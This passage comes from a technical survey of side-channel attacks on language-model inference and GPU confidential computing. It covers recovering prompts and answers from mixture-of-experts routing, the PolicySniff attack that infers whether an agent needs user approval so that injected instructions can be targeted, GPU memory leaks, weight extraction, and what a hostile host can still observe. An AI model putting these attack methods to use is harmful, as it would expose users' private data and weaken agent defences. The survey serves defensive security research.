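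During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert before processing them, so an observer can count how many tokens each expert receives but can't tell which ones. During decode, the model processes one token at a time, so an observer could learn exactly which six experts handled it. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts out of 64, and the answers in the largest test set contained only about 40,000 different tokens. The choices in a single layer could therefore carry more than enough information to identify a token.

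The researchers first checked that expert choices depend on sensitive content by recording the choices directly from the model's software. Prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia produced significantly different token counts in 353 of the 1,664 experts. Prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer, which are more alike, produced significantly different counts in 85.

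They then looked for side channels that give the same information.

| Victim runs on | What the spy measures | What it learns | Agreement with the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | How heavily the victim uses the core's caches | Number of prompt tokens per expert | Correlation of 0.90 |
| CPU | Which experts' memory pages the victim has reloaded | Experts used for each answer token | 99.2% |
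| GPU | Thread counts from Nsight, an NVIDIA profiling tool | Number of prompt tokens per expert | Correlation of 0.993 |
| GPU | Which address translations are in the last-level TLB | Experts used for each answer token | 94.3% |

The thread counts work because each expert calls its activation function once, in a kernel whose number of threads is proportional to the number of tokens. For the TLB channel, the spy clears the TLB, waits while the victim produces one token, then times a read from each expert's weights. A fast read suggests that the victim just used that expert. Neighbouring experts can share a TLB entry, so the spy sometimes counts an expert that didn't run.

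### How much of the prompts and answers came back

The prompts were synthetic medical texts, each mentioning one of 116 illnesses. The table shows how often a classifier named the right illness from directly recorded token counts. Random guessing would succeed 0.9% of the time.

| Type of prompt | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen1.5-MoE | TinyMixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form with a known template | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
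| Form with a template missing from the training data | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Short free text | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Long free text | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |

TinyMixtral has only four experts per layer, so its choices reveal much less. The other two models have 60 or more.

Ding and colleagues' headline figure of 99.8% is for short forms, where the text around the illness hardly changes. They reached it on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with the cache channel on the CPU and again with thread counts on the GPU. They did not report a side-channel result for free text. For short free text, the token counts gave the patient's gender with 81.1% accuracy and the patient's decade of age, from eight options, with 45.6% accuracy. A language model wrote the free-text prompts, and real patients' messages would probably vary more.

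A more ambitious attack is to reconstruct the answers. A simple statistical model, trained on 90% of the recorded expert choices, correctly predicted 93.6% of the tokens in the remaining answers. Using choices observed through the side channels, Ding and colleagues recovered 92.8% of tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. At the GPU rate, a 20-token sentence contains three or four errors. Many errors were harmless, such as "home" for "house", but one changed the year 1999 to 1989. When the training texts covered a different subject from the victim's answers, accuracy on directly recorded choices fell to between 67.8% and 86.3%.

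The bigger obstacle is access. The thread-count attack requires the spy to read profiling data about the victim's kernels, labelled by process. Ding and colleagues ran Nsight without administrator rights on their machine, but current NVIDIA drivers restrict access to the performance counters by default. The TLB attack requires the spy and victim to share a model library, because the spy measures how long it takes to read the same weights the victim uses. Separate GPU programs normally have their own copies of the weights, so most strangers on a shared GPU couldn't use this attack.

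Other users of the same model also disturb the TLB channel. The share of correctly identified experts fell from 94.3% to 85.1% with one competing workload and to about 68% with three. Batching would interfere with the attack much more. If a server decodes 32 unrelated requests together and each token goes to six random experts out of 64, about 96% of the experts in a layer run at every step, so knowing which ones ran reveals almost nothing about any one answer.

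### PolicySniff: learning an agent's approval rule

In *PolicySniff*, Fu and colleagues tried to learn whether an agent was instructed to ask the user before a consequential action, such as deleting a file, or to go ahead without asking. Their spy used the time-slice probe from TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, so it only timed its own kernels and needed no profiling data or shared weights. The result could help an attacker who plans to plant malicious instructions in a web page, because an agent that doesn't ask for approval is an easier target.

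The victim was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model running in software that executes each selected expert separately. Both versions of the rule had the same number of tokens and used the same action words in opposite roles. The server had already processed the rule and stored it in the KV cache, so during the measurement the GPU processed only the task, which was identical in both cases.

The rule still affected the work because the model reads the cached rule while it processes the task, and this changes which experts the router selects. In an early test with 24 tasks, the model ran 83 milliseconds faster on average under the rule that required approval. Every task took longer under the rule that activated more distinct experts.

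The attacker first runs every task under both rules on the same GPU and records reference measurements. It then measures two requests from the real victim and chooses the rule whose reference measurements are the closer match. In the main study, the researchers wrote 120 scenarios covering six kinds of operation and ran each under five conditions, such as whether the user had given or withdrawn approval. They fixed the method in advance and committed to their predictions before seeing the answers, so these scores are more trustworthy than most in this field.

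| Tasks | Rule identified correctly |
|---|---|
| User has not approved the action (the main test) | 94.17% |
| All five conditions | 91.08% |
| Both rules lead to the same decision | 88.82% |
| The rules lead to different decisions | 91.98% |

Guessing would give 50%. The third row is the most interesting because even someone who saw the agent's decisions on those tasks couldn't have told which rule it was following.

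The spy had to share the victim's GPU or MIG instance. In two earlier experiments, probes on a second GPU and in a neighbouring MIG instance detected no activity from the victim. Pausing for 5 milliseconds between probes reduced the slowdown from about three times to 1.5 times, but accuracy fell sharply, to 62.5%.

The attack reveals one bit of information, and the attacker must already know both possible rules, the exact tasks and the order of the requests. No other tenant could use the victim's GPU instance during the measurements. The study covers only one model, and production software may behave differently. vLLM merges the experts' work into a fixed series of kernels, which should weaken the signal. Fu and colleagues found that it launched the same 216 kernels in each of 360 decode steps. However, their attack targeted prefill rather than decode, and identical kernels can still take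 different amounts of time.

An operator can remove the signal by keeping the rule out of the model's input. In one test, the agent always proposed an action, and a separate program decided whether to ask for approval. The attack's accuracy fell from 95.83% to 37.50%, counting as errors the cases it couldn't classify. This drop is expected because the model received the same input under both rules. But the test used a fixed list of actions with reliable labels. An agent with open-ended tools would need another way to determine what an action does and whether the user has authorised it.

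### Reading leftover data directly

MoEcho and PolicySniff infer secrets from traces of the GPU's activity. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) instead describes a bug that let a program read data the previous program's kernel had left in local memory after finishing. Local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory, is a small, fast memory inside each compute unit. The bug affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm.

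In a test on a chatbot with 7 billion weights, running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the bug leaked about 5.5 MB each time a kernel ran and 181 MB per question. About 80 MB of the 181 MB was weights, enough for the attacker to recognise which open model the victim was using and then download it in full. The vector that enters the model's last layer is small enough to fit in local memory, so the attacker also read it for every answer token. Combining this vector with the downloaded weights of the last layer gave the token.

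The stolen answers contained some repeated, missing or wrong words but were easy to understand. The researchers had replaced one of the chatbot's matrix routines with a more conventional one that keeps the whole vector in local memory. They believe a more complicated attack would work on the original routine.

To fix the bug, the GPU has to clear local memory before another program's kernel runs. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips, Qualcomm had released a patch for some devices, and AMD was still working on a fix. NVIDIA and Arm said the bug didn't affect their GPUs. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes earlier bugs of this kind, including one in Intel's built-in GPUs. Clearing the memory stops such a leak completely, but a timing channel remains as long as programs compete for the same hardware.

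### Software attacks that obtain weights break the isolation

An unprivileged program can steal a language model's weights from an NVIDIA GPU, but the known attack reads them directly from memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine the physical memory each program can reach. This gave the attacker's program access to all of the GPU's memory, including the weights of a running language model. They used a timing side channel only to detect when the driver created new page tables.

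The attack worked on an RTX A6000 with memory error correction turned off, the default at two cloud providers the researchers checked. Turning it on stops the attack in its current form. The researchers did not test the attack with MIG or CC mode.

Reports that side channels leaked "parameters" don't always refer to weights. *Spy in the GPU-box* and *Leaky DNN* recovered the types and sizes of layers, although Lin and colleagues write that these attacks leaked model parameters. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) states that earlier GPU side-channel attacks had recovered only architectures. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that most research on software side channels has aimed at a network's architecture and other settings rather than its exact weights.

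### BarraCUDA: weights from electromagnetic signals

BarraCUDA recovers weights from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano boards, but the attacker has to open the device and place a probe near the chip. The attacker must also know the network's architecture and practise on an identical board.

The attack works because the GPU can't compute a convolution in one step. It multiplies inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, … and adds up the products in stages:

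s₁ = w₁x₁, then s₂ = s₁ + w₂x₂, and so on.

The attacker knows the inputs and tries every possible value of w₁ (256 for an 8-bit weight). For each value, the attacker calculates s₁ for many different inputs and predicts how strong the electromagnetic signal should be, for example from the number of 1s in the binary result. The correct value gives the predictions that best match the recordings. Once the attacker knows w₁, they can calculate s₁ and repeat the process for w₂.

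Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning the recordings took another day or two. Horvath and colleagues could then extract one weight every five or six minutes. The work is easy to divide among computers, so at five minutes each, a million weights would take over nine years on one computer or three and a half days on a thousand. GPT-Neo 1.3B would still take a thousand computers about 12 years.

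*Kraken* (2026), which also extracts weights from electromagnetic signals, argues that attackers often need only a subset of them. It reports a proof of concept in which signals from a language model on an RTX 4090 were detectable at a distance. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses the emissions from each decode step to extract answers and prompts.

### A software attack on weights inside a CPU

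Spielman and colleagues recovered weights through software alone, but their target network ran on a CPU, inside an enclave of Intel SGX, a TEE that protects a single program. Their attacker controls the host's operating system and can interrupt the enclave after every instruction to see which memory pages it used.

The leak comes from the activation function, which a network applies to each neuron's weighted sum. Many activation functions calculate an exponential, and the code for this takes different paths for different ranges of numbers. Suppose the attacker sets all inputs except x to zero, so that the neuron's sum is wx + b, where b is a constant called the bias. The attacker changes x until the code switches to another path, which happens when the sum reaches a known threshold t. If a second threshold t′ corresponds to the input x′, then

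w = (t − t′) / (x − x′).

The attack targeted a small network with 11 inputs. It recovered every weight and bias in the first layer, with an average error below 1% after about 20 runs per weight, but only some of the weights and biases in deeper layers.

A co-tenant on a GPU can't observe the victim this closely, because it can't stop the victim after each instruction and thousands of GPU threads evaluate the activation function at the same time. Still, the attack shows that a software channel can expose weights only if some operation's visible behaviour depends on their values. Mohammadi and colleagues describe another case, an attack on custom accelerators that used memory access patterns to extract weights as well as architecture. The visible behaviour of dense layers in standard GPU libraries doesn't seem to depend on weight values in this way.

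### What a stolen architecture is worth

Knowing the architecture can make it easier to fool a network. The attacker trains a substitute with the same architecture, finds small changes to an image that make the substitute misclassify it, and tries the altered image on the victim network. The altered image is more likely to fool the victim if the two networks are similar.

The clearest evidence that knowing a network's architecture helps an attacker comes from *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), also known as DeepSniffer. Attempts to make the victim give a particular wrong answer succeeded 14.6–25.5% of the time without knowledge of the architecture and 75.9% of the time with the extracted architecture. That attack needed physical access, but knowing just the network's family gave a similar benefit in the software attack on Jetson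 boards described earlier.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Energon had an average success rate above 93%. They attacked two of Google's image transformers with two standard methods for altering images, and success rates for the four combinations ranged from 83.38% to 98.63%. But they don't report how well the altered images worked without the stolen architecture, so the results don't show how much the side channel helped.

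They also built a substitute for a translation model, using the numbers of layers and attention heads that their attack can infer. Its translations scored about 93.5 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, but two competent translations of the same sentence should score highly anyway, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers tried three widths for a part of the network that the side channel hadn't revealed, and the choice hardly affected the score, which stayed between 93.08 and 93.53.

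Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker who copies a model by querying it and studying its answers. Finding the architecture through queries alone takes a lot of computation. The DeepSniffer paper cites an earlier method that needed 40 days of GPU time for a simple seven-layer network, even with the number and types of layers already known. A side channel could reveal the architecture without that search.

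The weights would still be harder to recover. Spielman and colleagues estimate that an established query attack needs around 100 queries per parameter for simple networks, and the attacker also needs the probabilities behind each answer. At that rate, GPT-Neo 1.3B would take 130 billion queries. Newer methods can do better on parts of a model. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite work that extracted an embedding layer from OpenAI's ChatGPT through its public interface, without any side channel. But if the victim runs a published model, the attacker only has to identify it and can then download the weights.

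## Which channels does GPU confidential computing close?

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode (CC mode) is meant to protect a customer from the machine's operator as well as from other customers. It encrypts data moving to and from the GPU, disables the performance counters and stops the host from reading the GPU's memory. The whole GPU also belongs to one virtual machine, which closes more side channels than the encryption does.

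### How a GPU joins a confidential VM

CC mode works only together with a confidential VM, whose memory the CPU protects from the host using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. By default, the CPU also blocks the GPU from this memory. Two editions of an NVIDIA white paper, Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023) and Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), explain how the VM comes to trust the GPU:

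1. The host turns CC mode on and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware clears its memory and sets up a firewall against the host.
2. The NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the VM, agrees on a secret key with the GPU's firmware. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which produces a shared secret even if someone else can read all the messages.
3. The VM requests an attestation report, a signed list of measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The signature traces back to a private key that NVIDIA burned into that particular chip. The VM includes a random number in its request, so the host can't pass off an old report as new.
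4. The customer, or an NVIDIA service, compares the measurements with the expected values. CUDA programs can run only after this check.

NVIDIA has published few details of the process, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined it on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They found that the driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys for the different kinds of traffic between them. They also found that the firewall hides 99.78% of the GPU's control registers, through which the host could otherwise inspect and control the GPU.

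Since the GPU can't read the VM's private memory, the driver encrypts each piece of data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the encrypted data from there and decrypts it. Results go back the same way. AES-GCM, the encryption method, uses a different number for each message, so sending the same prompt twice produces different encrypted data. It also detects altered or resent messages.

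NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the memory inside the GPU's package because it considers that memory secure against common physical attack tools.

### What NVIDIA promises about side channels

According to the white papers, CC mode is meant to stop software attacks, basic physical attacks such as tapping the PCIe link, attacks on the encryption, and attempts to reuse old software or data. The papers exclude denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. Side channels aren't listed separately in either group, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA would count a program that only times its own work as a software attack.

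Both editions have a passage headed "Side-Channel Attacks", but it covers only the server's remote-management hardware. A separate passage covers performance counters. Neither edition's running text mentions cache or timing attacks or claims that CC mode mitigates them.

Nertney's broadest claim in the 2023 edition is that encrypting the commands and other driver data that pass between the VM and the GPU "prevents side channel attacks on the user data". NVIDIA repeats this in a blog post about the H100. The claim is too strong, because encryption hides what a command contains but not the fact that the VM sent one. The August 2025 edition no longer includes the sentence, but that may not be a correction, since the whole performance section that contained it was removed.

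Neither edition describes a change to the GPU's caches that would stop a spy program from probing them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues note that cache attacks and attacks on MIG typically require the spy and the victim to share an environment with direct access to the GPU. In CC mode, the spy would first have to break into the victim's VM. This is possible, since researchers have found several flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, but an attacker who gets that far can probably read the victim's data directly and has little need for a side channel.

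### Performance counters and the developer mode

CC mode disables the GPU's performance counters to prevent side-channel attacks, according to NVIDIA. The 2019 restriction still lets administrators read the counters, but in CC mode neither an administrator inside the VM nor the host can read them.

Developers need the counters to find out why a program is slow, so NVIDIA offers a second mode, CC-DevTools, in which the counters work again. According to both NVIDIA white papers, the encryption stays on and only the parts needed for the developer tools differ from full CC mode, but NVIDIA's H100 blog post calls it a partial mode "with security protections disabled". A customer with real secrets should probably assume the protections are off.

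The host chooses the mode, so a dishonest operator could start the GPU in CC-DevTools without telling the customer. Attestation guards against this because it fails for a GPU in that mode, according to the August 2025 release notes for NVIDIA's confidential computing software (NVIDIA, 2025). In full CC mode, the driver also blocks all work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. In CC-DevTools, the GPU is already marked as ready, so a customer who skips attestation could start work without any warning.

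### Management controllers and sensors

Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets technicians manage the machine remotely. It has its own network connection and can normally read a GPU's temperature and performance counters. An operator could therefore observe a GPU through the BMC without running anything on the main CPU.

In CC mode, the GPU blocks any path through the BMC that leads to the customer's data and limits the other BMC paths to what Nertney and Mandakolathur call an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". It also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface.

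The white papers don't specify which readings count as card health. Temperature could easily be one, since a server has to control its fans. In reply to Chaudhuri and colleagues, NVIDIA advised disabling telemetry for confidential computing, which suggests that CC mode doesn't disable all of it automatically. This advice also offers little protection against a dishonest operator.

However, a host can't simply run nvidia-smi to get the readings. That tool relies on the NVIDIA driver, and in CC mode the driver that controls the GPU is inside the customer's VM.

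### What exclusive assignment closes

CC mode uses GPU passthrough, in which the host assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single VM. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPUs "are not shared among VMs". The victim's GPU therefore has no co-tenant, which most of the published attacks need.

| Channel | Why another customer can't use it |
|---|---|
| Time slices, L2 cache, TLBs, load/store unit, memory refresh | No other customer's program runs on the GPU |
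| Free-memory queries | Only the driver in the victim's VM can query the GPU |
| Delays in a shared driver (*PAGE404*) | Each VM runs its own driver |
| Probing a GPU's cache from another GPU | One VM has all the GPUs that can reach each other's memory |
| Data left behind by an earlier customer | The firmware clears the GPU before the next VM gets it |

Clearing the memory is a separate measure, but the other four rows follow from how the host assigns the hardware, so ordinary passthrough without CC mode would protect a customer from other tenants in much the same way. CC mode adds protection from the host, and attestation lets the customer check that this protection is on.

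Exclusive assignment gives the GPU to one VM, but if a company serves many clients from that VM, their programs can still compete for the GPU. NVIDIA's August 2025 release doesn't support MPS in CC mode, so separate processes would have to take turns, as the victim and spy do in TIMESLICE-SANDWICH. That release also lacks the CUDA function that calculates the time between two events, which such a spy would normally use, but the spy could time its kernels with the CPU's clock instead. NVIDIA says it may add both MPS support and the timing function later.

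The same release added support for several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU. Customers on such a server may still share PCIe switches and memory controllers, and the white papers describe no way of hiding contention for them. The attacks by Tan and colleagues and by Song and colleagues rely on this kind of contention, though neither team tested confidential VMs.

CC mode could make one cross-GPU attack harder. In Zhang and colleagues' Google Cloud experiment, a spy in one VM tracked another VM's NVLink traffic by reading the counters on its own GPU. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, a 2026 guide to running confidential containers, requires every GPU in a server to be in CC mode, which would disable the spy's counters too. But a dishonest operator might not follow this rule, and the victim might not be able to tell, because its attestation report presumably covers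 only its own GPUs.

### Models that need several GPUs

NVIDIA's confidential modes differ in how they treat the traffic between a model's GPUs:

| Mode | GPUs in one VM | Traffic between CPU and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Multi-GPU, Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

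The 2023 white paper described encrypted NVLink transfers for Hopper that used bounce buffers in the GPUs' own memory and reduced throughput. For Protected PCIe, NVIDIA dropped NVLink encryption to improve performance. The VM gets all eight GPUs in the server and the four switches that connect them, and attestation covers both. Other customers cannot send data over the same links, so they cannot run software attacks that measure NVLink congestion. Someone who physically tapped the links could still read the data.

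Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while the VM is running, so customers have to restart the VM to get new ones. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with administrator or physical access could collect encrypted traffic and try to break the key.

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for NVLink that runs at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The software arrived later than the white paper suggests. The paper's August 2025 edition describes the multi-GPU mode, but the release notes from the same month list support for Blackwell only with a single GPU per VM. A user in the thread later confirmed that an eight-GPU B200 system worked with driver 590, and *Reference Implementations* lists the B200 with both single-GPU and multi-GPU passthrough.

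Encrypting NVLink changes little for side channels between customers as long as one VM has all the connected GPUs. It mainly protects against someone who taps the hardware.

### Inline encryption on the PCIe link

Bounce buffers are slow because the CPU has to encrypt the data and copy it into shared memory. In 2023, NVIDIA measured about 4 GB/s between CPU and GPU in CC mode. At that speed, an 8-billion-weight model that takes up 16 GB loads in four seconds, compared with less than one second at 25 GB/s.

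Blackwell GPUs can avoid this with two industry standards. TDISP lets a confidential VM accept a device as trusted and then give it direct access to the VM's private memory. IDE encrypts the data in hardware as it crosses the PCIe link. The CPU and GPU must support both, and any PCIe switch between them must support IDE. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this approach as a future alternative, and that month's release used bounce buffers in every mode.

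Inline encryption would remove the shared buffer, so software on the host could no longer watch encrypted messages arrive there. The data would still cross the link, however, and neither method is designed to hide the timing or size of a transfer.

### Can customers share a confidential GPU?

The 2023 white paper listed passing part of a GPU to a VM as a use case and said that every H100 would support it. The August 2025 edition leaves this out. A user noted the omission in the forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU* and asked how to combine CC mode with MIG, but nobody in the thread had done it.

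A user in another thread, *MIG + Confidential Computing*, got an error when trying to turn on MIG in CC mode, and a reply said that the combination was not supported. But NVIDIA still says on its MIG product page that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs isolate each instance "with confidential computing", which suggests that the two can be used together.

*Reference Implementations*, which covers the version that NVIDIA released for production use in May 2026, states that "MIG and vGPU are not supported in CC mode." It is more recent than the white papers and much more specific than the product page, so NVIDIA had evidently not shipped either in CC mode by then. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the next version, 1.1.0, list B300 GPU support among the new features, but not MIG support.

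If NVIDIA does add MIG, customers will need more than encryption to protect them from each other. The memory-barrier attack in *Behind Bars* works without the counters or access to the encrypted link. CC mode would probably change the timing of kernel launches, because the driver has to encrypt its commands. An attacker would then have to record new training traces, but the change might not remove the signal. The MIG instances would also share the PCIe link and the card's total power draw.

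A shared GPU would also help a dishonest host. The host can't run its own programs on a GPU assigned exclusively to the victim, but with MIG it could start a second VM, give it a neighbouring instance and use any attack that works between instances. It could also keep other customers off the GPU while it measured, which would remove most of the noise that limits an ordinary co-tenant's measurements.

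### Newer platforms and other vendors

According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's next platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends encryption to every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack, including NVLink. NVIDIA calls this its third generation of confidential computing and says the platform's chips are in full production.

A rack of this size makes exclusive assignment more expensive, because few customers need 72 GPUs. Customers sharing a rack could still each have whole GPUs to themselves, but their traffic might pass through the same NVLink switches. Encryption wouldn't prevent congestion there, which Zhang and colleagues' timing attack relies on.

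Gu, Valdez and colleagues describe NVIDIA's system as the first commercial confidential computing system for GPUs. Earlier research designs had to work around hardware that their inventors couldn't change. Graviton (2018) required a modified command processor, so its inventors could only emulate it. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between CPU and GPU, but didn't protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Researchers have also designed TEEs for other AI chips, including IPUs (Graphcore's processors) and NPUs (a general term for neural network chips). TDISP isn't specific to NVIDIA, so other vendors can use it to connect their own chips to a confidential VM. Their customers' protection from co-tenants would depend on whether each VM also gets a whole chip.

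## What can a hostile host still observe in confidential mode?

In CC mode, the machine's operator, who controls the host, is the most important observer, ahead of other customers. The host can't read the data, but it still runs the confidential VM, manages its memory and carries its network traffic. It can also watch the bounce buffers and, unlike another customer, pause the VM while it measures.

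The most damaging attack so far recovers users' prompts from the CPU, where software prepares the text for the GPU. Researchers know much less about what the encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU reveals.

According to *SNPeek* (2025), Intel, AMD and Arm explicitly exclude leaks through page tables and CPU caches from the attacks their confidential VMs are designed to stop, which leaves customers to deal with those leaks.

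### What the encrypted copies show

The hypervisor manages the bounce buffers, as Yang, Sonji and Jog explain in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. AES-GCM hides a message's contents, but the ciphertext is only a short tag longer than the original. A host that watched the buffers could therefore see each message's timing, length and direction. It wouldn't need the memory-contention channel that Song and colleagues found, which remains untested in CC mode.

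Message sizes could help identify a model while it loads. The total gives the size of the weights, and the sizes of separate copies could give the dimensions of each matrix. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that the software decrypted a large copy from a B200 in pieces of about 517 KB. If copies to the GPU use similar pieces, a 32 MiB matrix would take about 65 of them, and a shorter last piece might show where the matrix ended. No one seems to have tried this.

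A host can learn little about the size of a small copy from how long it takes. Asad and Grunseid's bandwidth figures imply that 4 KB takes about 31 microseconds and 64 KB about 35. Above roughly 1 MB, the time grows almost in proportion to the size. Yin and Wang (2026) also found a fixed cost for small copies on two other Blackwell systems. They add that copies from one program don't run concurrently in CC mode, which might make it easier for a host to tell them apart.

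### How one copy per token would reveal the answer's length

The attack in this example is hypothetical, and no one appears to have published measurements of it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that researchers haven't systematically studied several side channels specific to language models inside TEEs.

Suppose a server handles one request at a time. It copies the prompt to the GPU as a list of token numbers, so a 600-token prompt takes 2,400 bytes at four bytes per token. The GPU then produces one token per decode step and copies each token's number back to the CPU, which uses it to build the answer. All these copies pass through a bounce buffer, so a host can learn the answer's length by counting the copies sent back to the CPU.

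If the host can detect only the first and last copies, it can still calculate the number of tokens T from the time between them:

T = 1 + (t_last − t_first) / d,

where d is the time per decode step. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a model with 9 billion weights took about 6.79 ms per step in CC mode. If the first and last copies were 2.037 seconds apart, the answer would have 301 tokens. An error of 50 ms in that interval would change the result by about seven tokens.

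CC mode may make the steps easier to separate. In another test, with 64 simultaneous requests, CC mode kept the serving software from overlapping these copies with other work, so the GPU waited after each step and the time per step rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms. Software patches remove most of that wait, but the server still has to copy the tokens back.

Several things would make the count less useful:

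- If the server processes 16 requests as a batch, one copy can carry 16 tokens. The copy might shrink by four bytes when an answer ends, unless the software always copies a buffer of fixed size. Even then, the host would have to work out whose answer had ended.
- With speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens at once, one step can produce more than one token.
- The server could return tokens in fixed blocks. Blocks of 64 would hide the exact count, but the user would see the answer arrive in bursts.

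The host may not need the GPU traffic, because it also carries the VM's encrypted network traffic. Many chatbots send each token to the user as soon as it is ready, so counting their packets gives roughly the same information as watching copies from the GPU. Those copies would reveal the most extra information when a service sends the whole answer at once or pads its packets.

### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

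Gu, Valdez and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined traffic in CC mode on an H100 attached to a confidential VM on an AMD server. They identified six paths, several of which involve the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU that manages the GPU's resources for the driver.

| Path | What it carries | What remains visible to the host |
|---|---|---|
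| Commands to the GSP | The driver's management commands and the GSP's replies | Message headers and positions in the queues |
| Memory copies with the GSP | Small blocks of data for the driver | Possibly whether a copy is large or small, from its duration |
| Memory faults | Encrypted reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each new report |
| Unified memory | Page moves and updates to address tables | Queue positions and progress signals of the channel that sets up the others |
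| Memory clearing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | The commands themselves and the signals that they have finished |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, kernels and launches | Unknown, because NVIDIA's code is closed |

The clearest leak is in the first path. Gu, Valdez and colleagues read the command queues from the hypervisor and found that the driver had encrypted the commands but not the headers. The headers include a sequence number and the number of queue slots that a message fills. When a message fills more than one slot, the host can use that number to identify the type of command with high accuracy. The host can also change the queue positions to repeat, skip or reorder commands, although it can't forge their contents.

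For the second path, they timed all 4,394 copies made between the VM's start and its shutdown, 453 from the GPU and 3,941 to it. Between 8 and 256 bytes, size had little effect on duration because the fixed overhead of a request to the GSP took up most of the time. Copies of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. Duration therefore distinguished two classes of size, which gives at most one bit per copy.

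We can learn little about neural networks from that result, because these copies carry the driver's own data, while weights and prompts normally travel through the GPU's copy engines. The researchers also timed the copies by intercepting them in the driver, apparently from inside the VM. They argue that a host could see the same difference by watching the command queue, but they don't report doing so.

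The unencrypted commands for clearing memory could matter more. They presumably specify how much memory to erase, so a host might learn the sizes of the blocks that a program frees. This would restore part of the memory-footprint channel that CC mode otherwise closes. Software that keeps memory for reuse instead of freeing it, as PyTorch and vLLM do, would reveal little this way.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues consider the fault pointer a low risk because memory faults are rare. That seems right for most programs, but those that use unified memory may be more exposed. They cause page faults routinely, and on ordinary GPUs such faults have helped reveal a network's layers.

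The researchers disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but the paper doesn't report a reply. They recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions, and either making requests to the GSP take constant time or adding random delays.

### Can the host count kernel launches?

The sixth path matters most for neural networks, because kernel launches allowed *Behind Bars* to identify language models across MIG instances. The two relevant studies disagree about how launches reach the GPU.

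Asad and Grunseid write that every kernel launch passes through the GSP's encrypted command channel. They measured 15.7 microseconds per launch in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. Their 9-billion-weight model needed about 185 launches per decode step, so a 301-token answer would involve more than 55,000 launches. If each launch moved an unencrypted queue position, the host could count every launch.

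Gu, Valdez and colleagues found instead that NVIDIA's CUDA software handles launches itself, without visibly involving the part of the driver that talks to the GSP. They suspect that the launches use separate encrypted queues. Their account is probably more reliable here, since they intercepted the commands to the GSP directly, while Asad and Grunseid were studying performance. But it doesn't establish what a host can see of the separate queues. Yang, Sonji and Jog add that requests from an Intel confidential VM to the GPU pass through the host, which might let the host time launches without looking at any queue. None of the three studies tried to identify a model this way.

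### Tracing the memory of a confidential VM

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) showed that a host can track which parts of memory an Intel TDX VM uses, even though the host can't read their contents.

TDX keeps the VM's page tables away from the host. The host can change them only through the TDX Module, trusted software signed by Intel. But a host sometimes needs to move or swap out a VM's memory, so the module lets it block pages temporarily. When the VM next touches a blocked page, it stops, and the host learns which page it was. The host unblocks that page, blocks the previous one again and lets the VM continue. By repeating this, the host gets an ordered list of the 4 KB pages the VM used.

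To see more detail, the host checks the CPU's cache, which stores data in lines of 64 bytes. It reads the same physical address as the VM but with the wrong encryption key. The read returns only zeros, but how long it takes depends on what the VM has done with that line. On one of the processors, a read took about 350 clock cycles if the VM hadn't used the line, over 150 more if the VM had read it, and up to twice as long if the VM had written to it.

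Hornetz and colleagues also found ways to detect this without a clock. One uses Intel's TSX feature, which runs a group of memory operations as a unit and cancels them all if another program interferes. Reading the VM's address cancels the group if the VM has the line in the core's L1 cache. In a standard test on an old encryption program, this method was right in every run after 100 encryptions per chosen input value. The timing method needed 2,000 and was right in 99.4% of runs.

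### Reading prompts during tokenization

Tokenization normally happens on the CPU, so a GPU in CC mode doesn't protect it.

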